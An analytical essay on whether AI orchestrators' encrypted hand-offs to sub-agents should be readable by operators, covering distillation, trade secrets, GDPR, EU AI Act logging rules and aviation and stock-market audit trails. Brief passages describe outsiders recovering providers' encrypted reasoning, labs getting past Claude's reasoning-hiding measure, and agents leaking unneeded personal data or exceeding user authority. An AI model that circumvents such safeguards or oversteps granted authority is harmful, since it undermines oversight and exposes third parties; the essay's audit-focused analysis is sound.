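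The experiments covered only maths tasks, and the students that went through both stages had at most three billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model. Javaheri and colleagues expect similar results for agents that do long coding jobs, because such agents produce many intermediate outputs, but they didn't test this. A defender of encrypted hand-offs could reasonably argue that instructions are harder to guess than the steps of a proof.

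Even so, a competitor trying to copy the system needs much less from a reconstruction than an auditor does. Javaheri and colleagues point out that reconstructed reasoning doesn't have to match the original as long as it helps the student. A competitor who saw the visible part of the login record could write "Update the integration tests for the new login code, and keep any tests that other teams use". This would be a better training example than the orchestrator's real instruction, but the developer couldn't use it because they need to know what the orchestrator actually wrote. Hiding the text is therefore likely to hinder auditing more than copying.

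### Whether hidden text stays hidden

Encryption helps against copying only if outsiders can't get around it, and they have already got around it for reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could recover reasoning that providers had encrypted. Javaheri and colleagues used a version of this attack on Claude and GPT models, but Google had already blocked the attack for Gemini when they ran their experiments. Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had got past a measure that kept Claude's raw reasoning out of its responses.

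These results raise the uncomfortable possibility that a well-funded lab could read Codex's encrypted instructions while an ordinary operator can't. They don't prove that anyone can recover those instructions, and providers can fix weaknesses once they know about them.

Encrypted text in a log can also put the operator at risk. According to *The Secrets of Model Distillation Offense and Defense*, researchers collected 6,708 agent logs that developers had made public and recovered the encrypted reasoning in them. They found 62 keys for online services and 33 passwords, among other secrets. In 64 cases, the secret had never appeared in the readable part of the conversation, so a developer who cleaned the visible text would have missed it. An encrypted hand-off could contain a password in the same way. Because the operator can't read the hand-off to find and remove the password, it has to treat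 the whole log as sensitive.

Other evidence, however, suggests that concealment can work when a provider keeps improving it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a more specific measure, quoting the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

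However, the figure measures how much reasoning is stolen, and a lab that gets less of it can still train on answers and summaries. Anthropic hasn't shown that the resulting student models are weaker. The figure is also irrelevant to hand-offs that the operator's own harness has to carry out.

Providers have other defences that don't affect the delegation record. Anthropic looks for groups of linked accounts, blocks requests that resemble distillation and can require customers it suspects to prove their identity. It also limits what its Fable model will do in cybersecurity. Zhipu, another of the accused labs, gave up on copying Fable's cybersecurity abilities and turned to models with weaker safeguards, including one from another US company. Javaheri and colleagues think examining many related requests together is more promising than changing the text of each response, although copyists make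 such examination difficult by spreading their requests over many accounts.

### The trade-secret argument

Even if hiding hand-offs did little to stop distillation, a provider could have a legal reason to hide them. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU law sets similar conditions. A provider that showed every customer its orchestrator's instructions, with no restrictions on their use, might later struggle to convince a court that they were secret. A cautious lawyer could recommend encryption for this reason alone.

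The claim that orchestration is valuable know-how is plausible. In the leaked version of Claude Code, the method for coordinating several agents was written mainly as a prompt rather than ordinary code. The prompt included instructions for the orchestrator not to approve weak work and to understand its workers' findings before giving them more to do. Smaller companies have the same concern. One considered letting customers connect their own accounts with AI providers, then realised they could see its prompts and work out much of how its product was built.

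But this argument applies best to standing prompts, which a provider's staff write once and use for every customer. The orchestrator's model, by contrast, writes each instruction for one job, largely from the operator's own request and files. An instruction such as "Clean up the integration tests" reveals nothing that a competitor would pay for. A collection of a million instructions might reveal how the orchestrator tends to divide work, and US law can protect such a compilation, but an operator investigating a failure needs only the instructions from its own jobs.

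Trade secret law also requires only reasonable measures to protect a secret. Companies regularly show secrets to customers and suppliers under confidentiality agreements without losing protection. A provider could similarly let operators read their own hand-offs under a contract that forbids them to publish the text or train on it. The contract wouldn't stop a lab that uses false identities, but it would help to show that the provider had tried to protect its secret.

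Encryption can't remove the limits of trade-secret law. US law generally allows a competitor to work out a secret by studying a product it obtained lawfully. If a competitor can infer an orchestrator's habits from visible commands and results, the secret may not be worth much. Some of the know-how is already public. Codex's harness is open source, and Barbaste and colleagues found that the developers of some coding tools have openly borrowed from each other's delegation prompts.

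### Instructions that act on the operator's computer

Critics of encrypted hand-offs also argue that an orchestrator's instruction is an action, not private reasoning. It directs another agent to work on the operator's files, so if the instruction is wrong, the operator suffers the damage and may be accountable to its customers for it.

A provider could reply that people often use software without seeing how it works. A company that buys an accounting program doesn't expect to read the source code. The provider could add that its own model writes the instructions on its own servers. On this view, a hand-off is an internal step in a service, and the customer is entitled only to the result.

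This comparison has some force for a service that runs entirely on the provider's computers and returns a document, but less for a coding agent. An accounting program follows fixed rules, which the vendor can test before selling it and the customer can test again. An orchestrator writes a new instruction for every job, so nobody can check it in advance, and a good instruction last week doesn't guarantee a good one this week. The operator also gave the agents their permissions, and it needs to know how the orchestrator used them before deciding whether to grant them again.

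The hardest case for the critics is an operator that is also a competitor. A rival lab could open an ordinary account, run thousands of jobs and request the readable hand-offs as audit records. Withholding the text from every operator would slow that lab down, but it would also stop the login developer from finding out why six test files disappeared. A provider could instead check who each operator is and limit how much readable text it gets, as controlled access usually does, because the lab and the developer differ in both respects.

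## Privacy and the case for keeping less

Hand-offs often contain information about people who work for neither the operator nor the provider. An orchestrator writes each instruction from whatever is in its context, so it may copy in a customer's details, a client's contract, a password or the address of an internal server. A company that stores the full text of its hand-offs also stores this information, so it has a legitimate reason to keep less.

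Passwords are the easiest of these to leave out. In agent sessions run by OpenAI, sub-agents inherit credentials for outside tools from the session's settings, so the orchestrator doesn't need to write them into a task. Personal data is harder to leave out because a sub-agent may need some of it.

### One support ticket, seven copies

Suppose the developer had added a support ticket to the request for the login job. A customer hasn't been able to log in since she changed her surname after a divorce, and the ticket gives her old and new names, her email address and her phone number. The cause is that the login form rejects hyphens. The tests need an invented name with a hyphen and nothing about this customer, but the orchestrator pastes the whole ticket into the third sub-agent's instruction. The ticket could then end up in all of these places:

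| Place | How the ticket gets there | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Session log on the developer's computer | The harness saves the request | The company |
| Delegation entry | The harness saves the instruction text | The company |
| Sub-agent's transcript | The transcript starts with the instruction | The company |
| Test file and its version history | The sub-agent uses the real names as test data | The company, by rewriting the history |
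| Trace store | Tracing software captures the models' inputs | The company |
| Provider's monitoring logs | The models run on the provider's servers | The provider |
| An outside tool's logs | The sub-agent sends the ticket to the tool | The tool's owner |

Some of these places hold many copies of the ticket. A harness usually resends the conversation with every model call, so if the third sub-agent calls its model 20 times and the tracing software saves each full input, that agent alone adds 20 copies to the trace store.

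The copies also disappear at different times. OpenAI normally keeps its monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but the owner of an outside tool decides how long to keep whatever the agents send it.

### How often agents pass on too much

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The median task gave the agents access to 29 sensitive fields, such as a diagnosis or a salary, but required only three. The researchers counted any unnecessary field in a message as a leak, even if both agents belonged to the same company. Messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of runs and final outputs in 27.2%. In a separate healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

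The rates would probably be lower for current models in ordinary use, because half the tasks included an attack and the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The gap between messages and final outputs is more informative. According to the paper, an auditor who checks only final outputs would miss 41.7% of violations. This understates the problem, because 41.7% of all runs leaked only in messages or shared memory, which is about 60% of the runs with a leak.

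These results support arguments both for and against logging messages. Storing every message creates another copy of any information the agents didn't need to pass on. But an operator that can't read the messages is unlikely to notice when its orchestrator passes on too much.

### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers information about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the login case this is the developer's company, and the provider would normally be a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. Several of the rules count against full logging:

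- The company may use only the personal data that is necessary for its purpose (minimisation).
- It may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation).
- It must protect the data against unauthorised access and accidental loss, and each extra copy gives it more to protect.
- It must erase a person's data on request in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data. It must also normally tell anyone it sent the data to.

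None of this forbids delegation records. Finding out why an agent deleted files is a legitimate purpose. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to show that they follow its principles, which is difficult without records. The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal duty, such as a minimum retention period, or to make or defend against a legal claim. If the locked-out customer sued, the company could keep records of the relevant hand-offs until the case ended.

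Before a failure, though, the company doesn't know which hand-offs it will need, and the chance that one will be useful is a weak reason to keep every customer's ticket for years. A sensible compromise is to delete the text after a short period, keep the metadata for longer, and suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a problem. But if the company deletes the text after 30 days and the payments team notices its missing tests on day 45, the developer will have only metadata to investigate with. Metadata can also be personal data if it identifies someone, so the company can't keep it forever either.

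### Erasing text from an append-only log

A hash chain makes any deletion detectable, so a company that erases a customer's details from one appears to have tampered with its log. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data-protection authorities, considered this conflict for blockchains, which are append-only ledgers that many participants copy. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) strongly discourage storing personal data on a blockchain as plain text. Parts of the guidelines don't cover blockchains that a single organisation controls, so they apply to a company's own delegation log mainly by analogy.

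The conflict was a common concern in the public consultation. The EDPB (2026) also recorded complaints about tension between the GDPR and the customer checks that anti-money-laundering rules require.

One remedy is to store the text in an ordinary database and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The company can then delete the text without changing any of the hashes. But an ordinary hash isn't enough to protect a short text, because someone can guess the text and check the guess. If the instruction was "Reset the password of customer 4821371", anyone who knows the usual wording can hash it with all ten million seven-digit numbers, which takes an ordinary computer seconds, and see which one matches. A keyed fingerprint prevents this:

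f = HMAC(k, m)

Here m is the instruction text, k is a secret key that the company stores separately, and HMAC is a standard function that combines the two. Nobody without k can check a guess at m.

After the company deletes the text, an investigator can still prove that the orchestrator sent an instruction to the third sub-agent at 10:04, but can't read it. If the company keeps the key, the investigator can use it to verify a copy from another source, such as the provider. But the company can also use the key to check guesses about the customer, so it hasn't fully erased the data. Destroying the key prevents this but leaves the investigator unable to verify any copy. The law is unclear about how far a company must go. The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final guidelines for not giving more guidance on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous.

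Another remedy is to encrypt the text and destroy the key when the text must be deleted. This works even if encrypted copies remain in backups, as long as no copy of the key survives. The protection may not last, because the text stays unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption, according to PPC Land's report on the guidelines.

Deleting a key destroys more evidence when more texts share it. With one key for the whole login job, erasing the ticket would also erase the instructions to the other two sub-agents. With a key for each hand-off, the company would lose only the third instruction, but the developer needs that one, and the words "Clean up the integration tests" would disappear along with the customer's phone number.

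A dishonest operator could also use an erasure request as an excuse to destroy evidence. The log should therefore record who ordered each deletion, when, why and which hand-offs it covered. An investigator could then see, for example, that someone erased three instructions the day after a complaint.

### Redaction before storage

Redaction at capture removes sensitive details before the harness saves the text. The third instruction might become "Clean up the integration tests and check the login of [customer 1], whose surname contains a hyphen." The redacted version would be enough for most investigations of the deleted files and would leave the company much less to erase later.

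The software first has to find the sensitive details. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared leak detection methods on 1,000 passages. Searching for planted markers and standard formats, such as social security numbers, found only 18% of the leaks, because agents usually reworded the information. Adding a language model raised this to 93%, but the combined method also flagged 4.8% of the harmless passages. A format search would probably find the customer's phone number and miss the mention of her divorce. Adding a model would help, but it would sometimes remove harmless words that a reviewer needs, and nobody could restore them.

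Placeholders also have to distinguish between people. If every customer becomes "[customer]", a reviewer can't see that an agent changed the wrong customer's account, which is the kind of error Zhu and Pu tested. Numbered placeholders avoid this problem. The harness should compute the keyed fingerprint before redaction, or it won't match the text the sub-agent received.

### Zero data retention

Some customers don't want the provider to keep any of their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company doesn't retain eligible API customers' prompts or responses after processing a request. Customers need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers.

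Zero data retention creates a problem for long jobs, because a model has no memory between calls. To continue a job, it needs its earlier reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to customers. OpenAI's servers therefore encrypt the reasoning, send it to the customer with the response, and keep no copy of either. The customer sends the encrypted reasoning back with the next request, as Codex does with encrypted instructions, and the model continues from there.

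According to OpenAI's technical reference *WebSocket events*, encrypted reasoning makes longer conversations possible for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't store. Codex has worked without stored requests since September 2025. OpenAI made that change for speed and simpler code, according to a note in its *Zero data retention (ZDR) usage* (2025), but the change also suits customers with zero data retention.

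Providers have their own reason to keep data, which is to detect misuse. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and only the combination looks like preparation for an attack. Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of retention with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It expected customers to dislike the decision, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

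Both companies have since moved towards storing the data with the customer. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, automatically examines related conversations and reports only the type and severity of a suspected problem to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that can keep the data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. In November Anthropic was still introducing this system in phases. It was offering some customers zero data retention in the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

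Under these arrangements, the customer's log may be the only lasting record of a hand-off, so a customer that deletes it can't expect the provider to have a copy.

### Whether privacy explains the encrypted hand-offs

The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may encrypt hand-offs in Codex for the same reason it encrypts reasoning, so that it can pass them along without storing readable text. This would explain why OpenAI keeps nothing and why the ciphertext ends up in the developer's log, but not why the developer can't read it. Codex still stores the rest of the conversation as readable text and sends it back when the model needs it, as it did with instructions until OpenAI began encrypting them in June 2026. By then, Codex had already worked without stored requests for nine months.

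OpenAI also encrypts hand-offs when it does store data. Some code examples in its Multi-agent guide let the company store responses and others don't, but the guide describes messages between agents as encrypted and makes no exceptions. OpenAI's agent sessions aren't eligible for zero data retention, and OpenAI stores their contents until the customer deletes them. Even for these sessions, OpenAI's technical reference allows both readable and encrypted text between agents.

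The encryption protects the instructions if someone steals the developer's log, but most of the log would still be readable. The developer could protect all of it with their own key. OpenAI might also want to make sure that nobody changes an instruction on its way to the sub-agent, but a digital signature would reveal any change and leave the text readable.

Private Safety Processing reverses the design of encrypted hand-offs. When OpenAI stores the data, the customer controls the keys and OpenAI's staff can't read the text.

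Encrypted hand-offs can even make it harder for an operator to protect privacy. If the customer with the new surname asks the company to erase her data, the company can search its readable logs for her name, but it can't tell which encrypted instructions contain her ticket. OpenAI also expects customers to investigate safety alerts using the information in their own systems, but that information is of limited use if the alert concerns an instruction they can't read.

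Privacy therefore explains the design of encrypted reasoning well, but it is a poor reason for hiding hand-offs from the customer. Preventing distillation and protecting trade secrets fit the evidence better, since both involve hiding the text from the people who use the product.

### Employees at the start of the chain

In a company, a delegation chain usually starts with an employee's request. A full record shows what the employee asked for, when they asked, and how quickly they approved risky actions. It may also contain private information, such as a request to rearrange meetings around medical treatment. Even if the company built the record to investigate failures, a manager could use it to compare employees' productivity.

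Storing the data with the customer protects it from the provider but not from the employer. Anthropic's new system sends warnings about suspected misuse to the customer's own reviewers, partly because companies already monitor staff for insider threats. This is a reasonable way to catch someone using a stolen password, but the stored data also covers the work of honest employees.

The GDPR limits this kind of reuse. A company that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one, and EU countries can add their own rules on monitoring at work. Before it starts logging, an employer should decide whether managers may use the records in performance reviews, and tell its staff. If employees expect their managers to read everything, some may switch to private AI accounts, which would leave the company with no record of that use.

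Hierarchical systems make it easier to protect employees' privacy, because most hand-offs are between agents. In the login case, the mistake occurred between the orchestrator and the third sub-agent, so a reviewer could have found it even if the record had used a code in place of the developer's name. The reviewer would need the name only if the fault led back to the original request.

But keeping less doesn't always protect employees. If the company keeps only metadata, the chain behind the six deleted files leads back to the developer, but the record doesn't include the wording of the developer's request, which would be their best defence.

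## What the law requires to be logged

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains the most direct legal duties to log what an AI system does. Its logging rules cover only the systems it classifies as high-risk, and it doesn't mention hand-offs between agents. In the United States, financial firms have older record-keeping duties that apply whether a person or an agent does the work.

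### When an agent is high-risk

Most coding and office agents are not high-risk. Under Article 6 of the Act, a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the laws in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III, which includes recruiting and managing workers, assessing people's creditworthiness and grading students.

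Reworking a website's login module is not on the list, so the Act's logging rules wouldn't require the developer's company to record anything about the deleted tests. The rules also don't cover an office agent that drafts emails, but they do cover one that ranks job applicants. Narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as putting CVs into a common format, are exempt unless the system profiles people.

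A coding agent that maintains software for a power grid is harder to classify, because Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act so that systems intended only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience no longer count as safety components. An ordinary coding agent therefore probably falls outside Annex III.

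An operator can also bring itself under the rules by changing an agent's purpose. If a company sets a general office agent to rank applicants, for example, Article 25 treats the company as the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then normally help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The amendment lets authorities enforce this duty with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

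### When the duties begin

The logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amended Article 113 moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

If a type of system is already on the market when the duties begin, its provider can keep selling it without meeting them until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider that replaces an agent's underlying model every few months would find it hard to argue that the design had not changed significantly.

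### What Article 12 means by events

Commentators often describe Article 12 as a duty to record every input and output. The wording, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is narrower. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
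- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor how it operates

The only detailed list in Article 12 applies to remote biometric identification, for example when cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the results. They don't have to record inputs that led to no match. If Article 12 already required every high-risk system to record every input, there would be no reason to list the matched ones.

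A hand-off is an event in the ordinary sense of the word, so a high-risk system should log every hand-off relevant to any of the three purposes. It is less clear whether the log must include the instruction text. Suppose a bank's orchestrator assesses loan applications and tells a sub-agent, "Treat frequent changes of address as a sign of unstable income." That instruction could put some groups of applicants at an unfair disadvantage. Metadata alone wouldn't reveal the problem, which is a good argument for logging the text.

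The provider could reply that it can find unfair treatment by comparing the bank's decisions across groups, without storing any instructions. The article's wording permits this argument, since it requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The argument for storing the text of the instructions is stronger when a reviewer has to explain one refusal, because a comparison of thousands of decisions won't show what happened in that case.

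### Oversight during the run

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but it doesn't mention logs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

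This gives operators a reasonable argument for readable hand-offs. A loan officer who sees only ciphertext can't notice that the orchestrator has told a sub-agent to penalise people who move house. But the article doesn't require the officer to see every step, and a provider could argue that readable results and a stop button are enough. That argument is more convincing for a system that recommends a decision and waits than for one whose sub-agents act on their own.

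Besanson proposes turning Article 14 into a check that the harness runs. Certain actions would wait for a person's answer, and the time allowed would depend on how long the action stayed reversible. The log would then record that oversight took place, although the person would still need enough information to make a sensible decision.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

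Claude Code deletes sub-agents' transcripts after 30 days by default, which would therefore be too soon for a high-risk system if the transcripts were part of its logs. The operator would have to change the setting or copy the transcripts elsewhere.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way. Neither article requires the system to record more than it already does. If the system writes only ciphertext to the operator's computer, the operator can comply by keeping the ciphertext.

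### The draft standards on logging

The Act leaves most technical detail to standards. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the matching legal requirement. No logging standard has been cited yet. The first standard published for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, and its citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

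Two logging standards are in development. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how to log AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1 connects that work to Article 12. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for public comment.

The November 2025 draft of the international standard, available as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, comes close to covering delegation. It names "decision handoffs" between AI systems as a possible source of log data but doesn't require anyone to record them. Its headings for events that trigger logging include software errors, user requests, attacks and model drift, but there is no heading for one agent giving another a task. The system must let a reader trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk and technically feasible.

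That draft could still help reviewers because it requires the provider to explain and justify, in its technical documentation, how it decided which events were relevant and which to log. A provider that left out hand-offs would have to give its reasons in writing.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An investigator needs more than this, because an orchestrator could give a sub-agent a careless instruction while the system as a whole stayed within its purpose. Logs that met the definition might not show which agent was at fault.

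In other respects the European draft is more demanding. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, such as an approval that never arrives. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires logs to be kept long enough to identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months.

CEN, one of the European standards bodies, expects to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The Commission must then review the standard before citing it. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation, so the schedule is possible but tight.

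To save time, the standards bodies may skip the final vote on delayed AI standards after a positive public consultation and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A request to add hand-offs could therefore come too late for the first edition. A separate draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for comment until 7 October 2026, according to the German standards body DIN (2026).

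### A bank, two providers and one instruction

Suppose that in March 2028 a bank uses a new orchestrator from provider A to assess loan applications. The orchestrator instructs an agent from provider B to check whether an applicant's income is stable. B's agent reports that it isn't, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant complains. The financial supervisor, which normally enforces the Act when banks use AI for financial services, then asks for the instruction that A's orchestrator sent to B's agent.

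Assessing creditworthiness is an Annex III use, so the system is high-risk. The duties and the likely evidence are as follows:

| Party | Duty under the Act | What it may have |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, as deployer | Keep the logs under its control and cooperate with the supervisor | Readable text, ciphertext or only metadata, depending on A's product |
| Provider A | Build the logging, keep the logs under its control, and give the supervisor access to them on a reasoned request | The text its model wrote, unless it deletes data after each request |
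| Provider B | Give A the information and technical access set out in their written agreement | The text its agent received |

If the bank's log contains the readable instruction, the bank must keep it and can hand it over. If the log contains ciphertext, the supervisor has to request the instruction from A. Trade secrecy would be a poor reason for A to refuse, because Article 78 requires authorities to protect the trade secrets they receive.

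But if A kept nothing, it would have no log to preserve under Article 19. The supervisor would then have to argue that A had broken Article 12 by building a system whose logs couldn't reveal the risk. A could answer that it had logged the hand-off as an event, so the uncertainty about instruction text would matter most in this case.

B's agent received the instruction in readable form, but B has no logging duty if it supplies only a general tool. B would have that duty if it sold the agent for assessing borrowers, because the agent would then be high-risk itself. If the bank connected the two products on its own, A and B might have no agreement with each other, and the bank might count as the provider of the combined system, which would require it to make its own agreement with B.

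The supervisor can also use the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. When a technology supplier supports a critical function, the Act requires the bank's contract with it to let both the bank and the supervisor inspect and audit the supplier. These rights help the supervisor find existing records, but they don't specifically require A or B to keep the instruction.

The 2026 amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to retain data needed to check compliance. This power covers only systems the office supervises, mainly those from the same corporate group as the underlying model, except in some sectors that have their own supervisors. An order made after the complaint couldn't recover text that had already been deleted.

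No article clearly requires any of the three companies to keep a readable copy. The bank can fix this before it connects the agents by requiring A to deliver each instruction in readable form and B to keep what it receives for the same period.

### Record-keeping in American finance

American lenders may have to keep more. Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application, for 25 months after telling the applicant its decision. The rule predates AI agents and doesn't mention them. An instruction to a sub-agent on how to judge the applicant's income arguably counts as such information, but one only to open a file probably doesn't.

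For brokerage firms, the main guidance comes from FINRA, the industry body that supervises them under federal law. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that multi-step tasks can be hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions and where to involve a person. For generative AI in general, it suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used.

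An instruction from one agent to another is the first agent's output and the second agent's prompt, so a firm that followed this suggestion fully would store it. If the firm's provider encrypted the instructions, the firm couldn't store them in readable form. The report creates no new legal duties, but securities rules already require firms to supervise their business and keep records, and they still apply when an agent does the work.

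### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

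Those standards could require readable records of hand-offs between the companies' own agents, since an auditor can't test a control without evidence that it worked. But the commitments apply to the companies that signed them, and a bank or software developer that uses their agents gains no right to the records unless the standards provide one. So an auditor hired by OpenAI might be able to read instructions that OpenAI's customers can't.

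## How other industries record delegated action

Airlines, stockbrokers, drug makers and software publishers depend on work that passes from one person or company to another. Their regulators and engineers have had to decide how much of this work to record and who may read the record. Their decisions help test the arguments for hiding hand-offs between AI agents.

### What the aircraft did and what the pilots said

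Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls. US airliners built since August 2002 must record at least 88 such measurements and keep the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio messages and the sounds in the cockpit, including engine noise, warnings and the pilots' conversations. Investigators line up the two recordings using events that appear in both, such as the moment a pilot presses the radio button.

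An aircraft's flight data recorder is like a log of an agent's commands, while its cockpit voice recorder is like the text of the agent's instructions. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. They descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours and had recorded over the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was.

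The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, still found several serious safety problems. But it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made decisions and coordinated, or what they thought they were looking at, according to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The login developer is in much the same position without the instruction text.

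The NTSB listed 14 cases of overwritten cockpit voice recordings between 2003 and 2018, and has counted at least 14 more since. The FAA's rule, published in February 2026, therefore raises the minimum recording time from two hours to 25 for newly built aircraft. Europe has required this for large new aircraft since 2021. In the US, the requirement covers airliners built since May 2025, while makers of the smallest affected aircraft have until 2029. Congress has separately ordered airlines to refit existing airliners by May 2030.

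A longer-running recorder adds little cost if the manufacturer installs it from the start. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, or about $6.6 million a year across all new aircraft. Replacing the recorders in 23,273 existing aircraft at $25,000 each would cost about $582 million. Similarly, operators of AI agents can easily add a field to a harness before a job, but may find it impossible to reconstruct that field's contents afterwards.

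Twenty-five hours of flight recording is usually enough for aviation because crews and controllers tend to notice a dangerous approach the same day. Missing test files might go unnoticed for weeks, so delegation records have to last longer.

### Hearing a recording without publishing it

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, maintained by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sets the international rules for air accident investigations. Under these rules, investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators can hear everything on the voice recorder. A country may release the recording for another purpose, such as a prosecution, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. Countries must also keep the audio from the public.

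US law forbids the NTSB to publish the audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. It publishes them at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. In a lawsuit, a judge can examine the unpublished material in private. If the parties couldn't otherwise get a fair trial, the judge may then let them use it under a confidentiality order.

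Pilots' unions still objected to the longer recordings. Of the 114 comments the FAA received, 37 raised privacy concerns. Some pilots feared that employers would misinterpret conversations and that crews would start to censor themselves, which could cause accidents. Others pointed out that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to the accident.

The FAA replied that its rules forbid it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder after the FAA returns it. The rules therefore restrict the regulator but leave the employer fairly free to use the recordings. Protection for employees whose requests appear in delegation records has the same weakness.

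Aviation is a good precedent for letting investigators read everything while the public reads only the relevant parts, but not for withholding hand-off text from the operator. Cockpit recordings are kept confidential so that pilots will keep talking openly to each other, a reason that doesn't apply to an orchestrator. The NTSB can also play a recorder in its own laboratory, whereas encrypted hand-offs in Codex are more like a voice recorder that only the aircraft's manufacturer can play. No public body has the NTSB's role for accidents involving AI agents.

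### Following an order through the stock market

When an investor buys shares, the order may pass through several brokers before it reaches an exchange. Regulators can follow the order in a database called the US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers and exchanges report to it each time they receive, send on, change, cancel or carry out an order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) calls this method a "daisy chain" in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

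Suppose an investor asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A sends the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange:

| Firm | Its number for the order | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A | A-17 | Received from a customer, sent to broker B |
| Broker B | B-52 | Received from broker A as A-17, sent to the exchange |
| Exchange | X-90 | Received from broker B as B-52, carried out |

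The central database matches A-17 to B-52 and B-52 to X-90, then gives all these events the same identifier. It is also designed to link orders that a broker splits or combines, much as an orchestrator divides a job and merges the results.

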